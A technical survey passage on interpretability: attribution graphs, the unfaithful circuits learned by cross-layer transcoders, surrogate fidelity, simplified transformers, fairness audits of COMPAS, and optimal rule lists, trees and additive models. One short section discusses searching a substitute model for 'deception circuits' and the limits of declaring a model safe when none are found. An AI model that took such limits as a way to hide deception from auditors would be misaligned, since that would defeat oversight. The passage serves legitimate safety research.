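A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answered requires knowing what switched off the "can't answer" features, but those features don't appear in the graph unless someone thinks to add them.

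### Reading the substitute as a whole

An attribution graph explains a single prediction. Its activations, error terms and attention patterns come from one prompt, so another prompt requires a new graph. Even prompts with the same answer can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

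The strength of the direct connection between any two features in the substitute is the same for every prompt. This strength, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector and the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers between them. In principle, a map of all the virtual weights would be a large part of an explanation of the whole model.

Almost every pair of features has some connection, and 10 million features make about 5 × 10¹³ pairs. The decoder vectors all add to the same lists of numbers, which are far too short to give every feature a separate direction. Two features can therefore have a large virtual weight even if no text ever activates both, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.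 In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

They try to remove the interference by combining each virtual weight V with data on how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) ÷ (average of aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature and aⱼ that of the later one. A pair that is never active together gets zero. The connections of the game feature made much more sense after this adjustment. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, that pair also gets zero, so the method removes some real connections along with the interference. The result also depends on the texts used for the averages, and it ignores influence that passes through attention.

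The analysis works better when limited to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. These connections describe how the substitute adds any two of these numbers, which is much closer to a model-level explanation than the graph for 36 + 59.

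Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can plot a feature's activation for every possible pair of numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they worked from ordinary text, such as when they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as harmful requests, which can't be plotted this way.

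### Mechanisms that the target model does not have

Even a complete and readable map of the substitute might not describe the target model. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. A substitute whose outputs match the target's may still contain features and circuits that the target lacks, or lack ones that the target has. In their example, researchers search a substitute for "deception circuits" and find none. They can conclude only that they did not find the mechanism in the substitute, which is a poor basis for declaring the target model safe.

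*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem on a tiny network with a known mechanism. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

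i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. The calculation takes two steps, and the second step uses the results of the first.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs, such as a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder therefore uses a lookup table that the network doesn't have, and leaves out the step that combines the two comparisons. Such a shortcut can also give different answers from the network on inputs outside the training set, such as fractions.

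The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. If a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 gains a second one of length 1 for a later layer, the length of the joined vector rises only to √2, about 1.41. A separate feature in the later layer with the same activation would bring the total to 2, as long as the activations are small enough that tanh has not levelled off. Training therefore favours extending an early feature over representing an intermediate step.

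There are signs of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2, an open model from Google, predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders found a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing it changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no corresponding feature, and its graph suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism, but the effect of suppressing the verb feature is some evidence that the model uses it.

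Barez and colleagues propose testing substitutes with interchange interventions. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a component's value from the first run into the second, and records how the output changes. If a feature in the substitute corresponds to a component of the target, the equivalent swap in each model should have the same effect. Training could also require the substitute to match the target's responses to these swaps as well as its ordinary values. In the tiny network, replacing the first layer's results would change the second layer's output but not the output of the substitute's shortcut. Such tests can refute a proposed mechanism, but they cannot rule out one that nobody has thought to test. Training a language model to be sparse from the start avoids the problem, because researchers then read the model itself rather than a substitute.

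Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a theoretical limit on how much the two models' internal calculations can differ, given how accurately the substitute reconstructs the target's values. Such a limit would probably need further assumptions, because the tiny network's substitute had no reconstruction error on any of the 16 inputs and still computed the answer differently.

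## When a close copy misleads

The tiny network had only 16 possible inputs, so one could compare it with its substitute on all of them. A loan model or a language model has too many inputs for that, so researchers measure fidelity on a sample, and the result depends on which inputs the sample contains.

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Suppose a tree agrees with a bank's network on 98 percent of employees but only 60 percent of self-employed applicants. If 95 percent of applicants are employees, the tree's fidelity is

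0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961

The bank then advertises to the self-employed until they make up half of its applicants. The tree and the network are the same as before, but the fidelity is now 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, build this dependence into their definition. The error of a tree T as a copy of a model c is the probability that T(x) ≠ c(x) when x comes from a distribution P, and the fidelity is 1 minus this error. They ask how deep a tree must be to reach any chosen fidelity, whatever P is. For a given model and any reasonably simple type of test, they prove that there are only three possibilities:

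1. Under some distributions, no tree can reach every chosen fidelity, however deep it is.
2. Some tree can always reach it, but no limit on the depth holds for all distributions.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of fidelity.

All three can arise with a network that refuses applicants whose debts exceed a third of their income. On a chart of income against debt, the boundary between approval and refusal is a slanting line. A tree that tests only income cannot follow the line, because two applicants with the same income can get different decisions. A tree that also tests debt can approximate the line with a staircase, but it needs finer steps the closer applicants are to the line.

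Suppose that all incomes are below £96,000 and that everyone's debts are at least £1,000 above or below the line. A staircase with 16 steps, each covering £6,000 of income, then separates the two groups perfectly. Four tests find the applicant's step and a fifth checks the debt, so a tree of depth five matches the network for all such applicants. Without that gap around the line, a small tree's high fidelity on this year's applicants doesn't guarantee high fidelity on next year's.

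### Agreement on the target's mistakes

An auditor often reads a surrogate to find out where the target model goes wrong. High overall fidelity is weak evidence that this will work. Suppose a network is wrong about 20 of 1,000 applicants, and a tree with 95 percent fidelity disagrees with the network on 50 of them. If all 20 errors are among those 50 disagreements, the tree gets those 20 applicants right and reveals none of the network's errors. The tree is wrong about the other 30, so its accuracy is 97 percent, only one point below the network's.

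In general, if the target is wrong on a fraction e of inputs and the copy's fidelity is F, the two models must share errors on at least e − (1 − F) of inputs. If this number is zero or negative, they may share none. In the example, fidelity would have to exceed 98 percent to guarantee a shared error.

This is the worst case. If the disagreements were spread evenly across all applicants, the tree would reproduce 19 of the 20 errors. For tasks with two classes, we can use a real surrogate's published accuracy and fidelity to work out where it falls relative to these two cases, because whenever the two models disagree, exactly one of them is right.

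Take the TREPAN tree for recognising promoters in DNA. The network was right on 90.6 percent of examples, the tree was right on 87.6 percent, and they disagreed on 14.3 percent. Let x be the share where only the network was right and y the share where only the tree was right. Then x + y = 14.3 and x − y = 3.0, so y = 5.65. The network erred on 9.4 percent of examples, and the tree got 5.65 points of these right, so it reproduced only 3.75 points, or 40 percent of the errors. The same calculation works for all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks:

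| Task | Fidelity where the network is right | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 97% | 83% |

On every task, the trees copied the network's mistakes less well than its correct answers. This is probably because a small tree keeps the broad pattern, which usually makes the network right, and loses the exceptions. Anyone with the true labels can calculate how often a tree matches the network's correct answers and how often it matches its mistakes, and it would be useful if papers reported both.

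A commenter on Barnett's forum post raised a similar problem with tree regularisation, which trains a network so that a small decision tree can copy it easily. Wu and colleagues had reported that the tree and the network agree on about 85 to 90 percent of test examples, and concluded that the tree's paths would be trustworthy "in a majority of cases". The commenter asked how to interpret the network's behaviour on the rest, and whether this much agreement is enough for safety.

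Barnett replied that the tree need not serve as the explanation. The penalty was meant to make networks easier to inspect, so that people could find the cause if something started to go wrong. The commenter then asked what happens if the failure is one of the 10 to 15 percent of cases where the tree and the network differ, and Barnett had no good answer.

The commenter's worry is realistic. On the promoter task, the network got 9 percent of all examples wrong, but those examples made up 40 percent of the cases where the copy and the network disagreed. Barnett's hope also needs separate evidence, because the penalty depends only on the network's outputs, and a network can compute simple outputs in a way that is hard to read.

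### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation of a model is especially valuable if it predicts what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether simplified copies of transformers can do this.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The network has to choose the right type of closing bracket. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets, so the network had to look a long way back. After training on 200,000 strings, they tested the networks on three kinds of new string:

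- **Familiar structures** have the same order of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but different types of bracket. "{()}" has the same structure as "([])".
- **Unseen structures** have a new order of opening and closing brackets, but no new levels of nesting.
- **Unseen depths** go beyond the 10 levels in the training strings.

The networks were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on unseen structures and right about 75 percent of the time on unseen depths.

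They seem to work in two steps. The first attention layer calculates how deeply nested each position is. The second uses this depth to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. To do so, it computes two lists of 32 numbers for each position, a key and a query, and attends most to the earlier positions whose keys best match the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways:

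1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most over 1,000 training strings. The simplified network keeps a few of these directions and discards the rest.
2. Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
3. One-hot attention gives all the attention to the single position with the highest score. Unlike the other two methods, it doesn't depend on a sample of strings.

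The rest of the network stayed the same, so Friedman and colleagues could run each simplified network on any string and compare its predictions with the original's.

With SVD, the copy needed only four dimensions to match the original's predictions on nearly 100 percent of strings with familiar structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied either copy would underestimate how well the network had learned the general rule.

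The strongest directions in the keys and queries capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These features are enough for most familiar strings, but the original network also uses finer differences in depth, which the simplification removes. On unseen structures, the simplified networks often attended to a bracket that was an even number of positions away from the right one. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

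One-hot attention had the opposite fault of being slightly more accurate than the original on unseen depths, though it matched the original closely on both familiar and unseen structures. In some deeply nested strings, the original gave the right bracket the most attention but also attended to other brackets, which led to a wrong answer. One-hot attention ignores the other brackets, so it hides the cause of the mistake. Someone who relied on this copy would overestimate the network's accuracy on unseen depths, and testing the copy on unseen structures would not have revealed the problem.

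Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied strings might reduce the gap in some cases. But SVD keeps whatever varies most, so it can drop a feature that accounts for little of the variation but is essential for unusual inputs. Researchers would also have to know in advance which unusual inputs to include.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. These networks had four layers with four attention heads each. The training data were Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The test data included new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

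Agreement was consistently lower for the new languages than for Java. This gap was larger when the network had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and common keywords. Agreement was not clearly lower for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

For repeated names, one head mattered much more than the others. Keeping only 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as low as 61 percent on the new languages. The head appears to be an induction head, a copying mechanism of the kind researchers most want to describe exactly.

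Friedman and colleagues found that agreement was lower overall on characters the original model got wrong, as it was for the TREPAN trees. They studied small networks and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

### A good copy of the model can be a bad model of the data

People may also read a surrogate to learn about the world, for instance to find out what makes medical insurance expensive. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a surrogate can be close to the network and still be a poor guide to this. The paper defines the linearity score of a network f as

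λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] ÷ Var(f(x))

where g is a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs and Var is their variance. A score of 1 means that g reproduces the outputs exactly, and 0 means that g does no better than always guessing their average. This is the usual R² measure of fit, with the network's outputs in place of the true values.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had high fidelity, with a linearity score of 0.92. When Eshbaugh compared the predictions with the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

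The linear copy was unlikely to beat the ordinary linear model, which by definition has the smallest squared error of any linear model on the data used to fit it. But if the network had correctly predicted the average cost for every kind of customer, its best linear copy would have been just as good. The shortfall suggests that the copy reproduced some of the network's errors but lost the nonlinear patterns that made the network more accurate. Eshbaugh gives no margins of error for these figures, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain.

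In another experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80 percent of the income range and tested it there and at both ends. The errors are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Part of the income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
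| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the top of the range, the network's error was almost 80 percent higher than in the middle, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same in both parts of the range, so it didn't show that the network was unreliable at the top. Someone who wants to know what drives house prices would do better to fit a readable model directly to the prices. A surrogate is useful for learning what the network does, including its mistakes.

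### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin thinks surrogates are a bad way to learn even this, at least for high-stakes decisions. A perfect surrogate would make the original unnecessary, and an imperfect one leaves people unsure which of its explanations to trust. When something goes wrong, people also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

A commenter on Barnett's post put the point about perfect copies more favourably. If an extracted tree is about as accurate as the network and just as fast, one can use the tree and treat the network as a step in training it. Frosst and Hinton recommended using their soft tree this way, although it was less accurate than the network.

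The point about perfect copies assumes that whoever reads the copy also decides which model to use. A regulator or journalist studying a company's secret model can't replace it, so they would still have a reason to care about the original even if their copy were perfect.

How much an imperfect copy matters depends on what the explanation is for. People who want to understand typical decisions can run both the network and its copy, and set aside the cases where the two disagree. This helps much less if they want to understand failures, because the failures may be the cases they set aside.

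Rudin also describes a real case in which a surrogate may have used different features from its target. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model that misses the true effect of age, for instance, could attribute part of that effect to race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

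### Surrogates as audit tools

Outsiders may have no alternative to a surrogate. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) propose a method for auditors who cannot run the model on new inputs and have only past cases with the model's scores and the real outcomes. The auditor fits one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes, then subtracts the outcome model's feature curves from the score model's to see where the scores are higher or lower than the outcomes justify. The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which features to investigate.

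Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scoring models they knew something about. One was a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate recovered these weights and gave all the other features a weight of zero.

A harder test used a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 features, but the police said the score used only eight and excluded race and sex. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others. The model fitted to real outcomes gave weight to the excluded features, so they contained useful information that the surrogate could have picked up by mistake. This is good evidence that a surrogate does not always confuse a feature with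 others that correlate with it.

The results for COMPAS are less clear. The surrogate scored African American defendants higher than the outcomes justified and white defendants lower. It also rated people aged 18 and 19 as low risk, although the outcomes suggested their risk was the highest. But none of the surrogates came close to copying COMPAS. Even random forests had a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

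Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from ProPublica's data and devised a way to test this. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the surrogate and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores the team studied.

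If the missing information correlates with race, the surrogate may have used race in its place. The audit is therefore evidence that COMPAS scores differed by race more than the recorded outcomes did, but not that COMPAS uses race as an input. Rudin's word "trend" fits this finding well, and an auditor may still have good reason to report the finding. Tan and colleagues also warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

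### How much error a use can tolerate

Scientists often gain understanding from approximations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still explains why a sealed container of gas may burst when heated. A surrogate may likewise provide genuine scientific understanding even though it only approximates a model's behaviour, contrary to a broader version of Rudin's objection described in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024).

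Some simplifications mislead. *SIDEs* (2024) gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021, which assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computing time, but it overstated farms' share of the pollution. The same limit might have been harmless in a model of the air beside a motorway, but here it distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people wanted to make.

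For surrogates, this means deciding on the use first and then asking how much error that use allows. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest treating fidelity, complexity and the region of inputs as quantities to trade off against one another. A user might set the fidelity they need and then see how complex the surrogate must be, or how small the region must be.

If a tree makes the same decision as a bank's network for 95 percent of applicants, their overall approval rates differ by at most 5 percentage points, because each disagreement changes the number of approvals by at most one. That may be accurate enough to forecast how many loans the bank will make. But for a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants, the two approval rates could differ by as much as 50 points, because all the disagreements might fall within that group.

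An auditor looking for discrimination would therefore need to measure fidelity separately in that group. If the tree and the network agree on all 300 of a random sample of its members, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the two disagree on less than 1 percent of the group. The auditor should also be wary of a surrogate supplied by the bank, since the bank could choose one that hides a feature the network uses.

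## Models small enough to read: sparse trees, rule lists and additive models

If a bank makes its decisions with a small tree instead of a network, the auditor can read the model itself, so there is no copy whose fidelity must be measured. But the bank needs a way to find the best model that is short enough to read, and to know how much accuracy it loses by using one.

### Searching for the best rule list

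In a rule list, each case gets its answer from the first rule that matches it. Most algorithms for learning rule lists are greedy and give no indication of how much better another list might be. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, which finds the best list and proves that no other list is better. The best list d is the one with the lowest value of

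R(d) = share of training cases that d gets wrong + λ × number of rules in d

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1 percent of the training cases.

The rules use conditions prepared in advance, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". The main experiment had about 122 conditions, enough for 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 211 million lists of four. CORELS never examines most of them. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates a lower bound for each unfinished list:

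b = share of all cases that the rules so far get wrong + λ × number of rules so far

Adding rules can't reduce b, because new rules apply only to cases that the earlier rules did not catch. Suppose λ = 0.005 and the best list so far has three rules and an error of 0.33, so its R is 0.345. If an unfinished list of two rules already gets 0.34 of the cases wrong, its b is 0.35. CORELS can then discard that list and every longer list that starts with the same two rules.

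Several other bounds shrink the search. A rule that correctly classifies less than a fraction λ of the cases can't belong to the best list, because removing it would reduce the penalty for length by more than it increased the error. If two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS extends only the more accurate one. And if two people have identical features but opposite outcomes, every list is wrong about one of them, so CORELS can count that error in advance.

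CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its list is the best. In a test on records of 29,595 police stops in New York, the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon. With λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds but needed 70 seconds to complete the proof. With λ = 0.0025, the best lists had 6 to 10 rules and the whole search took almost half an hour. Vidal and Ferry note that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

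### A complete list for predicting reoffending

Angelino and colleagues also used ProPublica's data on 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict whether a defendant would face a new criminal charge within two years, as 46 percent did. This is one of the complete lists that CORELS found with λ = 0.005:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict yes.
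3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior convictions, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Lists like this one averaged 66.5 percent accuracy across ten test sets, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions. The accuracies varied by almost two points from one test set to another, so the half-point difference is no evidence that the list is better. Random forests and seven other algorithms also showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from CORELS. All of these methods are fairly inaccurate, though, since always predicting "no" would be right 54 percent of the time.

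The list does not use race, and CORELS left race out of its best lists even when the data included it. But the lists still wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants much more often than for white defendants, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may be because the black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. Readers can see exactly how the list makes predictions, but they need data about the defendants to see whom its mistakes affect.

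The proof of optimality is also limited to the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions that people prepared, including the age bands.

### Searching for the best tree

The same approach works for decision trees, with a penalty for each leaf instead of each rule. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, describe an algorithm called GOSDT that minimises

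R(T) = share of training cases that T gets wrong + λ × number of leaves in T

If λ = 0.01 and a leaf misclassifies 0.8 percent of all training cases, GOSDT can skip splitting it, because a split would add at least 0.01 to the penalty and reduce the error by at most 0.008.

For each group of training cases that might reach a node, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best R for that group. The first upper bound comes from giving the whole group one answer, and the first lower bound comes from the unavoidable errors on identical cases with different correct answers. GOSDT then tries tests that divide the group in two, and adds the bounds for the two halves to get bounds for each test. If the lower bound for testing income is higher than the upper bound for testing debt, GOSDT can drop the income test without finding the best tree that starts with it. The search ends when the upper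 and lower bounds for the whole training set meet. If someone stops it early, the current tree's R can exceed the best R by at most the gap between those bounds.

GOSDT also saves work because it identifies each group by its members instead of the path that leads to it. Testing for a stable job and then for little debt selects the same applicants as testing in the opposite order, so the algorithm solves the problem for that group only once.

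Seemingly harmless shortcuts can rule out the best tree. Some earlier methods never placed an income threshold between two applicants with neighbouring incomes and the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which this restriction lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent.

An exact search can produce a much smaller tree than a greedy one. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares a greedy tree with 16 leaves to one with 9 leaves from the exact method GOSDT, both for the same standard test problem. According to Vidal and Ferry, several studies found that optimal trees were also a few percentage points more accurate on new data.

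In 2021, the best exact methods could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, sped up the search by several orders of magnitude, with a negligible loss in performance. Their algorithm searches exhaustively near the top of the tree and chooses tests greedily near the leaves, where a poor test does less harm because fewer cases reach it.

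### Additive models

A small tree is readable because it asks only a few questions. A generalised additive model can use many more features, but it limits how they combine:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

The whole model consists of a constant f₀ and curves fᵢ that each depend on one feature. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For a yes-or-no outcome, F is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

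In this model, a given amount of debt has the same effect on F for rich and poor applicants. A version with pairwise terms relaxes this:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pairwise term depends on two features, so a coloured grid can show it. The model still excludes effects that depend on three or more features at once.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to predict whether an applicant will default. The numbers below are invented. The constant of −2.20 corresponds to a default rate of 10 percent.

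| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution to F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | | −2.20 |
| Income | £28,000 | +0.40 |
| Debt | £9,000 | +0.25 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | −0.50 |
| Age | 45 | −0.05 |
| Income and debt together | £28,000 and £9,000 | +0.30 |
| Total | | −1.80 |

The predicted probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or about 14 percent. Without the pairwise term, the total would be −2.10 and the probability 11 percent.

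The contributions add up in F, not in the probability. The pairwise term raises this applicant's probability by 3 percentage points, but would raise the probability of someone at 50 percent by 7. In both cases it multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

### Boosting one feature at a time

The best-known modern additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released at Microsoft. It learns its curves through boosting, a method in which each new small tree corrects some of the errors that earlier trees left. Ordinary boosted trees can use any feature at any test. An EBM restricts each tree to one feature:

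1. Start with the constant alone, so that every curve is zero.
2. For each training case, calculate the residual, which is the true outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the next feature, and so on through all of them.
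5. Repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 cycles and a fraction of 0.01. If the average residual among people with low incomes is 0.2 when the first income tree is fitted, their part of the income curve rises by only 0.002. These small steps matter when features are correlated, as income and savings are. They split the effect the two features have in common between both curves, so the order of fitting hardly matters, whereas large steps would assign all of it to whichever feature came first. Savings may therefore predict well by themselves even if their curve is fairly flat.

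The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain the residuals and adds the most useful pairs to the model. It also repeats the training on random resamples of the data and averages the results. The variation between resamples gives each curve rough error bars. It then combines all the trees for each feature into one lookup table, so the bank can discard the thousands of trees and predict by looking up numbers and adding them.

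Neural additive models replace the trees with a small network for each feature, or for each pair, and add the outputs. The weights inside each network are hard to read, but the output of a single-input network can be plotted as a curve. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain that one might prefer networks because gradient descent cannot train ordinary decision trees, so trees cannot be trained together with a network that extracts features from raw data.

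### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a medical project that began in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds.

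Another system in the project learned readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might send asthma patients home, where their risk would be much higher.

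The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. But they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with 46 curves and 10 pairwise terms on data from 14,199 of the patients. The asthma curve showed the lower risk directly. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, perhaps because those patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that the rule-based system had not found the chest pain pattern, so nobody in the 1990s knew about it.

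The model is easy to edit because each term is separate. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 for one patient and everything else adds up to −2.2. The model then predicts a 7.6 percent risk of death. Deleting the term gives 10 percent, and changing its contribution to +0.3 gives 13 percent. Each term's contribution averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't systematically raise or lower the model's predictions.

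An expert may see that a term is wrong for the purpose but still not know the right value. The records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so the expert has to estimate their risk without it. Deleting the term may also leave part of the pattern in place, because the model has terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are more common among people with asthma. The usual accuracy test doesn't help, because test patients from the same hospitals received the same care, so a correct edit would probably make the model look slightly worse.

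Whether the original curve is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, while a doctor is deciding what that care should be.

The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve had an unusual shape, and the researchers found that nobody in the dataset had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 because normal values had all been coded as zero. The age curve was flat until 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement or changes in health insurance, but Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations rather than causes, and would change if the model had different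 features.

A small tree extracted from a network can reveal similar problems, but it may omit a feature that the network uses. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, readers can see every term.

This advantage weakens as the number of terms grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained its predictions for three patients by showing the six largest terms for each, instead of examining the whole model.

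### Early evidence on accuracy

The additive models in these two papers mostly did as well as random forests and boosted trees, though many people assume that readable models are less accurate. The table shows each model's AUC. For the last five tasks, the boosted-tree figure is the better of the XGBoost and LightGBM results.

| Task | Cases | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Random forest | Boosted trees |
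| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death from pneumonia | 14,199 | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital | 296,724 | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.784 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,043 | 0.804 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| Income | 32,561 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
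| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.981 |

These comparisons come from researchers who developed the additive models. Nori and colleagues also ran every model with its default settings. LightGBM scored only 0.685 on credit card fraud, which suggests that some methods could have scored higher with other settings.

### Why a simple model might be good enough

There is also a theoretical argument that readability often costs little. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is close to that of the best model f*:

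{f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε}

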